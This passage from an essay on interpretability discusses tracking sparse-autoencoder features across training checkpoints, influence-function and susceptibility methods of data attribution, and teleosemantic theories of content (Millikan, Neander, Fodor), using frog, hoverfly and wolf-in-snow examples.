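A positive value means that the feature was helping the model to choose correctly. The Relative Indirect Effect (RelIE) of a feature at checkpoint t compares this with its effects at the other checkpoints:

RelIEₜ = |IEₜ| / (|IE₁| + |IE₂| + |IE₃|)

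For example, if the indirect effects at three checkpoints are 1.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the relative effects are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Bayazit and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients, which is faster than switching off each feature but does not guarantee that the effects are causal.

They applied the measure to Pythia-1B after it had trained on 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. A feature for the word fragment "-ans", as in "vans", had relative effects of 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15 at those three points. For a feature that responds to plural nouns for people, such as "students", the effects were 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30, and for a preposition feature they were 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99. Among the features with the largest effects, detectors of single tokens were generally replaced by detectors of grammatical classes. This shift continued after the model's accuracy had levelled off. In BLOOM-1B, features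 for a single language were similarly replaced by features that several languages share.

These results show a change in which features contribute most to the model's output. They do not show that the "-ans" feature turned into a feature for plural nouns, and a crosscoder could hardly have shown this, since it gives each feature a nearly fixed firing profile. Ge and colleagues found a similar succession in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Three features were, one after another, the main contributor to the choice of verb. These features mark compound subjects, or phrases like "near the desk" and where they end. Someone who identified features only by their effect on the verb might mistake these three for one.

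RelIE can also hide a reversal, because it ignores whether an effect is positive or negative. A feature with an effect of +0.4 at one checkpoint and −0.4 at another gets the same relative score at both, even though it first improved the model's performance and then hurt it. That difference would be important for a claim about what the feature means.

The effect criterion can also date a feature too late. He and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read from Pythia-6.9B's activations whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural. By step 512 the classifier was almost always right, while the model's own choice of verb was still no better than chance. The information was present, but the output weights could not yet use it. He and colleagues then trained several small models that differed in how quickly the output weights learned. When these weights learned faster, the delay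 between the information appearing and the model using it was shorter, and the final loss hardly changed. When a feature begins to affect the output may therefore depend on a different part of the network.

In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a network's activity its behaviour depends on. They split the activations of seven models, at eight checkpoints each, into components, and reduced the components as far as they could while preserving either the activations or the model's predictions. They typically needed 73% of the total component weight to preserve the activations, but only 6.6% to preserve the predictions. Rebuilding the activations from that 6.6% was almost as inaccurate as replacing every activation with the average, but the models' accuracy typically fell by only 0.8 percentage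 points.

A crosscoder learns to rebuild activations, so many of its features may describe activity that has little influence on the model's predictions. However, Bernas and colleagues did not follow individual components across checkpoints, so their method cannot show when a feature such as "deception" starts to matter. They also measured only one prediction per passage, and a component that is unimportant for that prediction might matter in longer outputs.

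### Features that last

Stecher and colleagues focused on lineages present at four or more of the six checkpoints after step 0. They found 49 such features in Pythia-410M and 51 in Pythia-160M, which had 2,408 active features in the layers they studied at the end of training. Thirty-seven of the 51 were already present at step 1,000, when their firing profiles were close to their final form but their directions bore almost no resemblance to the final ones. Stecher and colleagues conclude that the inputs a feature responds to settle before the direction it writes in.

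The feature selection weakens this conclusion. A feature counted as persistent only if its firing profile stayed similar from checkpoint to checkpoint, so it is no surprise that these profiles settled early. This rule would have excluded a feature that kept its direction while its firing profile changed. A fairer test would also select features with stable directions and check whether their firing profiles settled late.

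Another of their experiments shows that the criteria can conflict. In the final version of Pythia-160M, they replaced each persistent feature's direction with its direction from step 1,000 and left its firing unchanged. This raised the loss by 0.96 nats. (A rise of one nat means that the probability the model gives to the correct token typically falls to about 37% of what it was.) Removing the features raised the loss by 0.90 nats, so keeping them with their old directions was no better than removing them. They were the same features as at step 1,000 when judged by firing profile, but they no longer had the same effect. The old directions may have worked well in the network at step 1,000, whose later layers had developed alongside them.

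Stecher and colleagues also argue that persistent features are especially important to the model. Removing them raised the loss most, with an uncertainty range of 0.51 to 1.26 nats. Removing a nearly equal number of broad features that had not persisted raised it by 0.57 nats, but the range for that estimate, 0.27 to 0.90, overlaps considerably with the first. Removing narrow features made almost no difference. In Pythia-410M, removing persistent features again had the largest effect, at 0.52 nats, but removing narrow features raised the loss more than removing broad non-persistent ones did, by 0.24 nats compared with 0.14.

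A more serious problem for anyone interested in meaning is that nearly all the measured importance came from the persistent features that are hardest to interpret. Stecher and colleagues divided the 51 features by how confidently a language model could label them. Removing the 32 with clearer labels raised the loss by 0.001 nats, which is indistinguishable from zero. Removing the other 19 raised it by 0.91 nats, though this estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 0.06 to 2.55. Many of these 19 respond to things like corrupted characters, fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters, and HTML separators. A long lineage is therefore not evidence that a feature represents something as recognisable as deception.

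It is also hard to tell early on which features will last. Stecher and colleagues trained a predictor on six properties of how features fired at step 1,000. Given one feature that would persist and one that would not, it ranked the persistent one higher about 80% of the time. But only 37 of the 3,198 active features persisted, and of the 37 that the predictor rated most likely to persist, only 4 did. That is about nine times better than chance, but a team that monitored only those 37 would miss almost 90% of the features that persisted.

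### Features that exist before training

Some features seem to exist before training begins. Stecher and colleagues report that about 35% of the persistent features in Pythia-160M were weakly active at step 0, when the weights were still random (elsewhere in the paper the figure is 39% or 40%). Ge and colleagues also found many features at step 0, especially in the first two layers of Pythia-160M.

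Networks with random weights can produce features that are easy to label. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on trained Pythia models and on versions with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each feature, and the researchers tested how well the description predicted where the feature fired. In many settings, particularly with the larger models, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones.

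The features themselves differed, however. Those in random networks tended to fire on only one or a few tokens, even in deeper layers. In trained networks, features in deeper layers responded to a wider range of tokens, suggesting they were more abstract. A plausible explanation is that even a random network gives each token its own pattern of activations and passes some of that pattern on to later layers. An autoencoder could therefore find a feature for the word "lie" before the model has learned anything about lying.

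An autoencoder can also score well when parts of it are random. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed parts of their autoencoders at random values and trained only the rest. The resulting features scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7–9% of these features, mostly the most common ones, although these autoencoders accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. Stecher and colleagues used the fourth type, which recovered 43%, but a rare feature might still seem to form at a certain checkpoint only because the autoencoder had missed it at earlier ones.

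The choice of checkpoints can also create or remove early features. He et al. trained crosscoders on the output weights of Pythia-1B and found that 24% of the features appeared early and then decayed when the checkpoints included the very start of training, but only 0.02% did when the checkpoints began at step 256.

A feature that exists at step 0 can't have arisen because of anything it did for the model. On etiological theories, a feature's function depends on why training kept it, so the first point in its lineage is no guide to its function. The early history could still be useful evidence of what the feature represents. If the lineage begins with a random feature for the word "lie", and the firing profile has hardly changed since, the label "deception" probably overstates what the feature represents.

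### What a lineage shows about meaning

The criteria give different answers both for the "deception" feature in the invented history and for the persistent features that Stecher and colleagues studied.

| Criterion | "Deception" feature before and after it fires on jokes | Persistent features at step 1,000 and at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Firing profile | The same if it fires on few jokes, different if it fires on many | Mostly the same |
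| Decoder direction | Depends on whether the direction has turned | Mostly different |
| Effect on outputs | The same, since the model still predicts that somebody will be fooled | Different when tested in the final network |

On some theories of content, whether the feature's responses to jokes are errors depends on the criterion for counting it as the same feature, even though the network's activations are the same either way. Dretske's early theory is one example, because it relies on the feature's learning period. If the feature that fires on jokes is the same one that fired only on lies, that period could have ended before the jokes appeared, and the responses would be errors. If it counts as a new feature that replaced the old one, its learning period must include jokes, and the responses are correct.

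Other theories depend less on this choice. Whichever criterion researchers use, the feature still represents lying on Millikan's and Papineau's theories and a mismatch on Neander's, because the useful firings kept the same benefit and the same cause when the feature began to fire on jokes. The constitutive claim therefore doesn't always require an exact answer about identity, but a defender of Dretske's theory would need one.

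The criterion used to match features determines what a lineage can be evidence of. Matching by firing profile can show when a pattern of responses first appeared and how long it lasted, but it can't provide independent evidence that the feature kept its meaning, because researchers built the lineage from features that respond to similar things. It is also likely to miss the most interesting changes, since a feature that suddenly starts responding to something new will usually count as a different feature.

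To find out whether a feature's meaning changed, researchers need to track it by something other than what it responds to, such as a neuron's position in the network. Cammarata could describe one neuron's progress from "iy" to "diy" to "do it yourself" because it was the same neuron throughout, even though its first and last firing profiles have almost nothing in common. If researchers had matched features by firing profile and saved no checkpoint during the "diy" stage, one feature would have seemed to disappear and another to form.

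## Finding the data that shaped a feature

A lineage can show when a feature formed, but not which training data shaped it. If the "deception" feature appeared between steps 5,000 and 10,000, the model may have trained on millions of passages in that interval. The lineage doesn't show whether crime novels contributed more to the feature than courtroom transcripts or scam emails. Data attribution means estimating how particular training examples changed what a network learned.

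### Giving one example more weight

The simplest way to measure an example's contribution is to remove it, train the network again and compare the results. Doing this for every example would cost far too much, so researchers usually estimate the answer from a network they have already trained. An influence function estimates what would happen if one example had counted slightly more:

1. Let L(θ) be the total loss on all the training examples and ℓᵢ(θ) the loss on example i. Suppose training has reached weights where the gradient ∇L is zero.
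2. Multiply the loss on example i by 1 + ε, where ε is small. At the new best weights, ∇L + ε∇ℓᵢ = 0.
3. A small move Δθ changes ∇L by about HΔθ. Here H, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives that records how sharply the loss curves in each direction.
4. The weights therefore move by Δθ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇ℓᵢ.
5. Any quantity φ that depends smoothly on the weights changes at the rate

influence of i on φ = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

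Suppose a network has a single weight θ and two training examples, with losses ½(θ − 1)² and ½(θ − 3)². The total loss is lowest at θ = 2, where H is 2 and the second example's gradient is −1. If φ is simply θ, the second example's influence is 0.5. Giving it 10% more weight should raise θ to about 2.05, and the exact value is 2.048. The estimate is much worse for large changes, such as removing the example, where it gives θ = 1.5 but the exact value is 1.

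### Flat directions

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu et al., 2025) explains that this calculation fails in neural networks because step 4 requires inverting H. H has no inverse if the loss surface has a flat direction, along which the weights can move without changing the loss. Suppose the network in the example has two weights and uses only their sum. Any two weights that add up to 2 then fit the data equally well. The data still determine how the sum would change if the examples changed, but not how either weight would.

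Flat directions are changes inside a network that don't affect its performance, which makes them a particular problem for studying features. For example, doubling a unit's activation and halving its outgoing weights can leave the output unchanged. If φ is that unit's activation, the training loss doesn't determine how φ would respond to a change in the training data.

A common remedy is to add a small constant to the diagonal of H, which penalises changes to the weights. In the two-weight example, each weight then has an influence of about 0.25, but this even split comes from the penalty, not the data. Researchers also have to approximate H, because it has a row and a column for every weight. Kreer and colleagues point out that a leading approximation, EK-FAC, has errors that no amount of extra data would remove.

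Their own method replaces the single set of trained weights θ* with a range of nearby settings, and gives settings with a lower loss a higher probability:

p(θ) ∝ exp(−L(θ) − (γ/2)‖θ − θ*‖²)

The constant γ controls how close the settings stay to θ*. Giving example i more weight makes settings that do well on it more probable. The average value of φ then changes at the rate

influence of i on φ = −Cov(ℓᵢ, φ)

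The covariance is positive if φ and the loss on example i tend to rise and fall together. This formula doesn't require an inverse, but γ still affects how far the settings spread along a flat direction.

Suppose there are only two equally likely settings. In one, the loss on a passage from a crime novel is 1 and the "deception" feature's activation on a test passage is 0.8. In the other, the loss is 3 and the activation is 0.4. The covariance between the loss and the activation is −0.2, so the influence is 0.2. Giving the crime novel passage 10% more weight would raise the average activation by about 0.02.

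In practice, researchers sample settings by taking many small training steps with random noise added, and record ℓᵢ and φ at each one. Kreer and colleagues tested the method by retraining image networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The method predicted the retrained networks' losses about as well as EK-FAC did. It did worse when they fine-tuned Pythia-14M, which they attribute to the difficulty of sampling a language model's weights. Researchers also have no established rule for choosing γ, even though what the method measures is defined partly by γ.

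### From predictions to parts of a network

In those tests, φ was the loss on another example, but it could also be a feature's activation. For the "deception" feature, φ might be the average activation on 500 passages that contain lies. This is straightforward for a neuron, but for a learned direction, researchers must hold the direction fixed while the weights vary. That makes sense only close to one checkpoint, because the feature's direction changes during training.

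Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, apply the classical formula to individual parts of a language model. They choose a φ that measures what the part does and include only that part's weights. Their framework covers neurons and sparse autoencoder features, but they report only preliminary experiments on autoencoder features, with a few examples.

Chen and colleagues' main experiments concern attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. An induction head is an attention head that continues sequences that occurred earlier in the text. If a text mentions "Harry Potter" and later "Harry", the head makes "Potter" more likely. They used φ to measure how strongly a head promoted the correct continuation in random sequences that repeated.

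Researchers ranked training examples by their influence on induction heads in four Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million weights. They then retrained the models through the period when these heads form, and either cancelled the updates from up to 10% of the examples or duplicated those examples. The ranking identified examples that affected the heads' formation, since cancelling the most influential ones slowed it and duplicating them sped it up, while doing the same to random examples had little effect.

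Even so, the heads eventually reached a similar strength in both cases. They also kept developing when Chen and colleagues cancelled the updates from 95% of the examples during part of this period. The influential examples affected how quickly the heads formed more than whether they formed. Likewise, a feature may not need any particular small set of examples to form.

The calculation includes only a head's own weights, so it leaves out examples that affected the head by changing earlier parts of the network. This omission could be serious for a "deception" feature, which would depend on a lot of earlier processing to work out who is speaking and what they know.

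### Influence that changes during training

A classical influence function gives each example a single score, as if the order of training did not matter. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) argue in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* that an example's influence should change as a network develops, and can reverse.

In one experiment, a small network learned the properties of eight objects, including a dog, a cat, a sparrow and a pine. The network first learned to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then dogs from cats. While it was separating animals from plants, the dog example helped it learn about the sparrow, because the two share the properties of animals. When it began to separate mammals from birds, the dog example made the sparrow harder to learn. Retraining the network without the dog example showed a similar change in the dog's effect on learning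 about the sparrow.

Lee and colleagues also removed the dog for just 100 passes through the data, starting at different points in training. The removal had its largest effect when it coincided with the period of peak influence. For the cat, removing the dog was most harmful around pass 3,000 and most helpful around pass 6,000.

Their explanation is that influence depends on which solution the network is using and can peak when it moves from one to another. Suppose the weights could be in either of two phases, U and V, with probabilities π_U and π_V. The covariance between the losses on examples i and j is

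Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ) = π_U Cov_U(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ) + π_V Cov_V(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ) + π_U π_V gᵢgⱼ

where gᵢ is the average loss on example i in phase U minus its average loss in phase V, and gⱼ is the same for example j. The first two terms average the covariances within the phases, and the last comes from the difference between the phases.

If the gaps are 2 and 1, the last term is 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 0.5 when the phases are equally likely and 0.9 × 0.1 × 2 × 1 = 0.18 when they are split 90 to 10. It contributes −0.5 and −0.18 to the influence, respectively. Since φ is now a loss, a negative influence means that example i helps with example j. If the covariance within each phase is −0.3, the total influence is −0.2 when the phases are equally likely and +0.12 at 90 to 10. Example i therefore helps with example j in the middle of the transition and hinders it near either end.

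This formula describes an idealised learner that spreads its probability over many settings of the weights, whereas gradient descent follows a single path. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the connection between the two is not yet well understood, so the evidence from retraining matters more. They also tested the importance of timing in a language model with 3 million weights. For 500 steps at a time, they quadrupled the loss on tokens that complete a repeated sequence. Doing this very early delayed or prevented the formation of induction heads. Doing it after step 4,000 made the heads form as early as step 5,000, compared with about step 7,000 in ordinary training.

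In another experiment, Chen and colleagues took influential examples from different stages of training, inserted them all into the same period, and found that examples from every stage were effective. This is compatible with Lee and colleagues' result, which came from varying when the network received the extra emphasis. The same passage could therefore have quite different effects on a feature depending on when it appears in training.

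An influence score is also weaker evidence about the past than its name suggests, because it measures how sensitive the current weights are to an example. Lee and colleagues can calculate it for examples that the network has not yet seen, and *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) computes such scores without access to the training data. Two networks with identical weights but different training histories would get the same results if the scores were computed from the same texts. A score from the finished network is therefore evidence about the feature's past only if the network was similarly sensitive when it trained on the example, so scores from earlier checkpoints are better evidence.

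### How parts of a network respond to a change in the data

Influence functions start with an example and estimate its effect. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, start with a change in the mixture of training data, such as a little more computer code, and estimate how each part of the network would respond. They call the response a susceptibility. If q is the original mixture and q′ is code, the new mixture is

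q_h = (1 − h)q + hq′

Let φ_C be the amount by which the overall loss changes when only the weights of part C move away from their trained values. The susceptibility is the rate at which the average of φ_C changes as h increases from zero, divided by a constant. It works out as

χ = −Cov(φ_C, L′ − L)

where L′ is the loss on code and L is the loss on the original mixture. Replacing L′ with the loss on a single token gives a susceptibility for that token in its context.

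The susceptibility is negative when changes to an attention head that raise the overall loss also tend to make a certain token less likely, which suggests that the head helps to predict that token. It is positive when those changes tend to make the token more likely, which suggests that the head normally suppresses it. Baker and colleagues looked for the main patterns in these numbers and found one that distinguished the induction heads, and the heads that work with them, from the other heads. They found it in all four versions of a 3-million-parameter model, which differed in their starting weights and in the order of their training data.

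In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) followed the same models through training. Each model has 16 attention heads, so every token in context has a list of 16 susceptibilities, one per head. They plotted the tokens in two dimensions, placing those with similar lists close together. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, tokens that complete a repeated sequence moved away from the others as the induction circuit formed. Earlier studies had dated this circuit by other methods, so it was a good test of the approach.

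The plots also showed an unexpected separate group, which the researchers named the "spacing fin". It consisted of spaces and line breaks that followed other spaces. Tokens further out along the fin tended to have more spaces before them, in some cases hundreds, so the model apparently learns to distinguish spaces by how many others come before them. All four versions of the model developed a similar overall arrangement, even though they used different heads for tasks such as induction.

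Wang and colleagues didn't need to guess in advance that the model counts spaces to discover the spacing fin, which is an advantage over choosing a φ for a suspected meaning. But they can't yet explain how the model counts, and they note that the way their tokeniser splits spaces probably makes the fin more prominent. Their experiments were on whole attention heads in a very small model. The method could extend to a neuron, which has its own incoming weights, but a learned direction has no weights of its own to vary.

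### Training again on different data

Retraining a network on different data is the strongest test of what shaped a feature because it actually changes the network's training history. But if training a small model takes an hour, retraining it without each of a million examples in turn would take about 114 years on the same machine. Researchers therefore remove large groups of examples or change a general property of the data, usually in small models.

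Researchers also have to repeat each experiment, since networks trained on the same data from different starting weights can differ. They then have to decide which feature in the new network, if any, corresponds to the original one, which raises the same problems as matching features between checkpoints. Induction heads are easier to match because a simple test on repeated sequences can identify them in any network.

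Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models from scratch to find out what determines when these heads appear. They varied the batch size B, which is the number of passages in each training step, and the context size C, which is the number of tokens in each passage. The step at which induction heads emerged was approximately

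U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

With batches of 16 passages of 1,024 tokens each, the formula predicts that the heads will emerge after about 2,800 steps. Doubling the batch size reduces this to about 2,170 steps, although the model will have read more text by then (71 million tokens instead of 46 million). Model size made no significant difference.

Across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, the predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986. Part of this agreement is automatic, because the number of tokens is the number of steps times B and C, which also appear in the prediction. Still, the formula shows that when a feature forms can depend heavily on settings unrelated to its meaning. A feature's early appearance in one model is therefore weak evidence that it represents something simple.

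Aoyama and colleagues learned more by changing the text itself. They kept the batch and context sizes fixed and varied the share of passages in which a pair of adjacent tokens occurred more than once. With more repetition, induction heads developed faster and became stronger, but the point at which they began to form did not clearly change. When only 30% of passages contained a repeated pair, no induction heads emerged. Selecting passages this way could also have changed their subject or style, so they ran further experiments with artificial text. In that text, frequent and reliable repetition of nearby pairs was also enough to produce induction heads.

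In experiments like these, researchers can vary one property of the training data and see whether the feature still forms. An influence score cannot isolate a single property this way because it applies to a whole passage.

### From cause to reference

Even a complete and accurate list of the examples that produced a feature would not establish what the feature represents. Induction heads, for instance, respond to repetition in any kind of text. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, the examples that most sped up their formation included LaTeX and XML (two formats for marking up documents), database rows, and the meaningless string "Aczg" repeated over and over. Formatted documents contain a lot of repetition, so someone judging the examples by their subject matter might wrongly conclude that the heads represent computer formatting.

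Chen and colleagues checked this by having a language model extract the patterns in the influential examples and write programs to generate artificial text containing them. Adding this text to the training data raised the induction scores of four models by about 10–16%. But they already knew what induction heads do, and had defined φ accordingly. For the "deception" feature, φ could measure activation on lies or activation on jokes, and the examples that most increase each may differ. Choosing between the two already involves a guess about what the feature represents.

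The most influential examples may lack the property that the feature represents. If φ is the feature's activation on lies minus its activation on honest statements, the most influential passages might all be honest statements that sound like lies, because the network learns from them when the feature should stay inactive.

An example can also strengthen a feature by changing weights that the feature shares with other parts of the network, even if the feature's activity didn't help on that example. An influence score measures only how much stronger or weaker the feature would be if the example had been given more weight in training. It doesn't explain why training kept the feature, which is the information required by theories that derive content from etiological function.

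Finally, the examples may have several things in common, as photographs of wolves in snow do. In the invented history, a researcher could correctly trace the "deception" feature to the lies in the novels and still not know whether it represents lying or a mismatch, because those passages contain both.

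## Candidate meanings that always occurred together

The difficulty of telling lying from a mismatch is an example of the most serious objection to the idea that history fixes what a feature represents. If two properties always occurred together in training, even a complete record of the examples and the feature's responses to them gives no reason to think the feature represents one property rather than the other.

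### Wolves and snow

Suppose a network learns to label 1,000 photographs, 500 of wolves and 500 of dogs. One of its units fires exactly when there is snow in the picture, and when it fires, later layers favour the answer "wolf". The table shows three possible training sets and how much information the unit would carry in each.

| Set | Wolves in snow | Wolves without snow | Dogs in snow | Dogs without snow | Bits about snow | Bits about wolves |
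|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 0 | 0 | 500 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 450 | 50 | 50 | 450 | 1 | 0.53 |
| C | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 1 | 0 |

Half the pictures show wolves, so someone who hasn't seen a picture needs 1 bit of information to know which animal is in it. Suppose a share p of the pictures that make the unit fire show wolves, and the same share of the others show dogs. The uncertainty that remains once we know whether the unit fired is

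H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

In set B, p is 0.9 and H(p) is 0.47, so the unit carries 0.53 bits about wolves and 1 bit about snow. In set A it carries 1 bit about each, so comparing its firings with the pictures could not show whether it represents wolves or snow.

### The frog and the fly

Philosophers usually discuss this problem with the example of a frog. A state in the frog's brain makes it snap at small, dark, moving things, many of which are flies. Jerry Fodor assumed, unrealistically, that in the frog's surroundings all flies are small, dark, moving things and all small, dark, moving things are flies. In outline, his argument is:

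1. Selection kept the brain state because it helped frogs to eat.
2. Snapping at flies and snapping at small, dark, moving things would have caught exactly the same flies.
3. The history of selection therefore fits both "the state is for detecting flies" and "the state is for detecting small, dark, moving things".
4. If content depends on function, nothing determines which of these the state represents.

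The two readings differ in what counts as an error. A frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake if its internal state represents flies, but not if that state represents small, dark, moving things.

In *Against Darwinism*, Fodor distinguishes selecting something from selecting *for* something. Suppose a grandmother breeds zinnias to sell, and the plants that fetch the best prices also have the most elaborate roots. She selects plants with elaborate roots, but she selects for price, because that is what she has in mind. If plants with simpler roots sold better, she would choose those. Because natural selection has nothing in mind, Fodor sees no basis for claiming that it selected frogs for catching flies rather than for catching dark dots.

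*Darwin and Disjunction* replies that a representation counts as solving a problem, such as finding food, only under some descriptions, and that biologists' theories of foraging depend on choosing the right description. But biologists' need for the right description doesn't show that the history of selection determines which description is right.

Gradient descent has no intentions, but the people who label the photographs do. They care whether a photograph shows a wolf, not whether it shows snow. Because they choose the labels but not the network's units, their interest in wolves is a better guide to what the network's answer is for than to what the snow unit is for.

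### What made the response useful, and what caused it

Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, argues that a function depends on what explains past successes, and that many descriptions fit those successes without explaining them. Her example is the male hoverfly, which catches passing females by flying to intercept them. Females are all about the same size and fly at about the same speed, so the male can set his course from the image on his retina. If the image is at angle a and moves at v degrees per second, he turns by

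a − v/10 ± 180°

For an image at 60° moving at 100° per second, this is a turn of 130°. Suppose no male has ever met a female whose image moved at 500° to 510° per second. A rule with an exception for those speeds would fit every past success equally well. But the exception explains none of them, just as a fur-lined coat's red colour doesn't explain why it is warm.

This argument excludes contrived readings, such as "snow, except near a lighthouse" when no training picture contained a lighthouse. Millikan acknowledges that it assumes a real difference between natural properties and artificial ones. The argument doesn't settle whether a feature represents wolves or snow, because both are natural.

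On Millikan's theory, the correct candidate is the one that made the response useful. Catching a small, dark thing helped frogs only when it was nutritious, so the frog's state represents food. In set B, answering "wolf" in response to snow was right for 450 wolves and wrong for 50 dogs. The unit improved the network's answers because of the wolves, so on this theory it represents wolves, and its firings on the 50 dogs are errors. Papineau's theory gives the same result.

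On Neander's theory, what a state represents depends on what caused the response. The frog's visual system can't detect nutritional value, so the frog's state represents something small, dark and moving. The unit in the network fires on a dog in snow but not on a wolf on grass, so on this theory it represents snow and made no errors in set B.

As with the "deception" feature, both sides can accept the complete training history, because they disagree only about which part of it matters.

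Set A is harder for Millikan's theory than for Neander's. Neander's theory still gives an answer because a complete history includes the weights, which determine whether the unit would have fired on a wolf without snow, even though set A contains no such picture. Millikan's theory has more difficulty because the loss depends only on whether the network's answer matches the label, and the labels in set A would have been the same if they had marked snow instead of wolves. A defender of the "wolf" reading has to appeal to something outside the network, namely that the people who labelled the pictures would also have labelled a wolf on grass "wolf".

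### How far to follow the chain

The disagreement about set B persists even though 100 of its pictures show wolves without snow or snow without wolves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the reason with an imaginary population of antelopes. A change in their haemoglobin lets them take up more oxygen, so they can live on higher ground, where they find better pasture and therefore survive more often. Selection favoured the change for all of these effects, and it is unclear which of them is its function.

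In *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, Bergman (2021) describes the frog's case as a similar chain. The frog tracks small, dark, moving things in order to track flies, and tracks flies in order to track food. Bergman adopts Neander's terms "low content" for the readings closest to what the animal can detect and "high content" for those closest to what benefits it. A representation with low content is true more often, but one with high content is more valuable when it is true. In set B, snow is present on 100% of the unit's firings and a wolf on 90%. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1 point, answering "wolf" earns 1 point whenever there is a wolf, but only 0.8 points on average when there is snow.

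Neander objects that Millikan's theory gives no good place to stop adding conditions to what a state represents. A male hoverfly leaves descendants only if the female he catches is fertile and lives long enough to lay eggs, so on Millikan's theory, it seems, he misrepresents a female that a bat is about to eat. Millikan replies that a state can have such a specific content only if the visual system can pick up information about it, and nothing in the image of a female indicates that a bat will eat her.

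Papineau uses his idea of specific functions to stop the chain. The specific function of the frog's prey-catching system is to catch insects, not to digest them, so the signal represents a flying insect. Papineau used to think the content was indeterminate, because the signal could equally belong to the larger systems for swallowing or digesting prey. He now argues that the signal is specifically a component of the prey-catching system, because one identifies it only by dividing that system into its parts. Bergman objects that this still allows the reading "non-poisonous flying insect", because the frog has no other system for avoiding poisonous ones.

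Nicholas Agar combines the candidates, so that the frog's state represents small, dark, moving food. Applied to the unit, this approach would give the meaning "wolf in snow". Firing on a dog in snow would then be an error, but not firing on a wolf on grass would be correct. In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga argues that all existing accounts fail to solve the problem and proposes another version of teleosemantics.

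### The token, the word and the thing

Neander's approach has the opposite difficulty, because snow is not the nearest cause of the unit's firing. Snow in a scene affects the network only through a pattern of bright pixels. In a language model, a wolf can affect a feature only if somebody writes about it and a program converts the words into tokens. If each link in this chain affects the feature only through the next, then

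I(feature; tokens) ≥ I(feature; words) ≥ I(feature; wolf)

where I is the number of bits that the feature carries about each. A link can lose information about the wolf but can't add any. A theory on which a feature represents whatever it carries most information about would therefore never have a reason to prefer the wolf to the tokens. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, similarly argue that theories based on information alone assign content at the wrong distance.

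People represent distant things. Someone who sees a chair across the room tries to walk over and sit on it, which would make no sense if they represented only the light reaching their eyes. Bergman reports that many philosophers reject Neander's answer that responding to the light is only a means of responding to the object.

Millikan can say that a frog's detector represents food rather than a pattern of light, because light doesn't feed the frog. This answer is less helpful for a language model in pre-training, where the loss depends directly on tokens, unless the model predicted those tokens by tracking wolves.

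Experiments can rule out some of the nearer candidates. If a feature fires on "wolf", "Wolf" and "WOLF", which often have different tokens, it isn't a detector for one token. If it also fires on a description of a grey animal howling with its pack, but not on "he wolfed down his lunch", it isn't a detector for the word. But it might still represent a long list of alternative phrases. Similarly, if Dretske's bacteria could also sense light, their inner state might represent "magnetic north or reduced light" rather than the lack of oxygen.

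### Retraining with the properties separated

For Fodor, the difference between "selection" and "selection for" depends on what would have happened in other circumstances. If selection favoured frogs for catching flies, it would not have favoured the same snapping had most dark dots been pellets. Nobody can repeat the frog's evolution to test this, but researchers can retrain a network from the same starting weights on set C, where snow does not predict the animal.

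In set B, answering "wolf" whenever there was snow gave 400 more right answers than wrong ones. In set C, the same response gives 250 of each, so strengthening it would not improve accuracy overall. If the new network forms no snow unit, the original unit probably formed because snow was a sign of wolves. If a snow unit forms anyway, there must be another reason. It might have existed in the starting weights, or it might help the network separate a white animal from its background.

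If no snow unit forms, Fodor's test supports the claim that training selected the original unit for detecting wolves. But a follower of Neander can accept the result and still hold that the unit represents snow. On this view, training favoured a response to snow because snow accompanied wolves, and stopped favouring it when the two no longer occurred together. The experiment shows why responding to snow was useful, which both sides already agreed on.

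The retrained network might instead form a unit that responds to the shape of an animal's muzzle. This would show that the network can learn to recognise wolves by their appearance when snow doesn't help, but not that the original unit represented wolves, since that unit never responded to their appearance.

### Which property a network learns

Researchers have built training sets much like set A. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which Shah and colleagues joined pairs of small images. Every example in one class combined a handwritten 0 with a car, and every example in the other combined a 1 with a truck, so a network could classify the examples perfectly from either half. Shah and colleagues trained many kinds of network, including large ones and groups of networks working together. All of them relied entirely on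 the digits, and replacing the vehicles did not change their answers. The 2026 work reports a way to find networks that do use the vehicles, so this training set is compatible with either solution.

The training examples favoured neither half, but the networks Shah and colleagues trained favoured one, and replacing the vehicles was an easy way to find out which. A test may therefore be able to settle which of two properties a feature in a finished network responds to. The dispute between Millikan's and Neander's theories is different because it remains even after researchers know exactly what the feature responds to.

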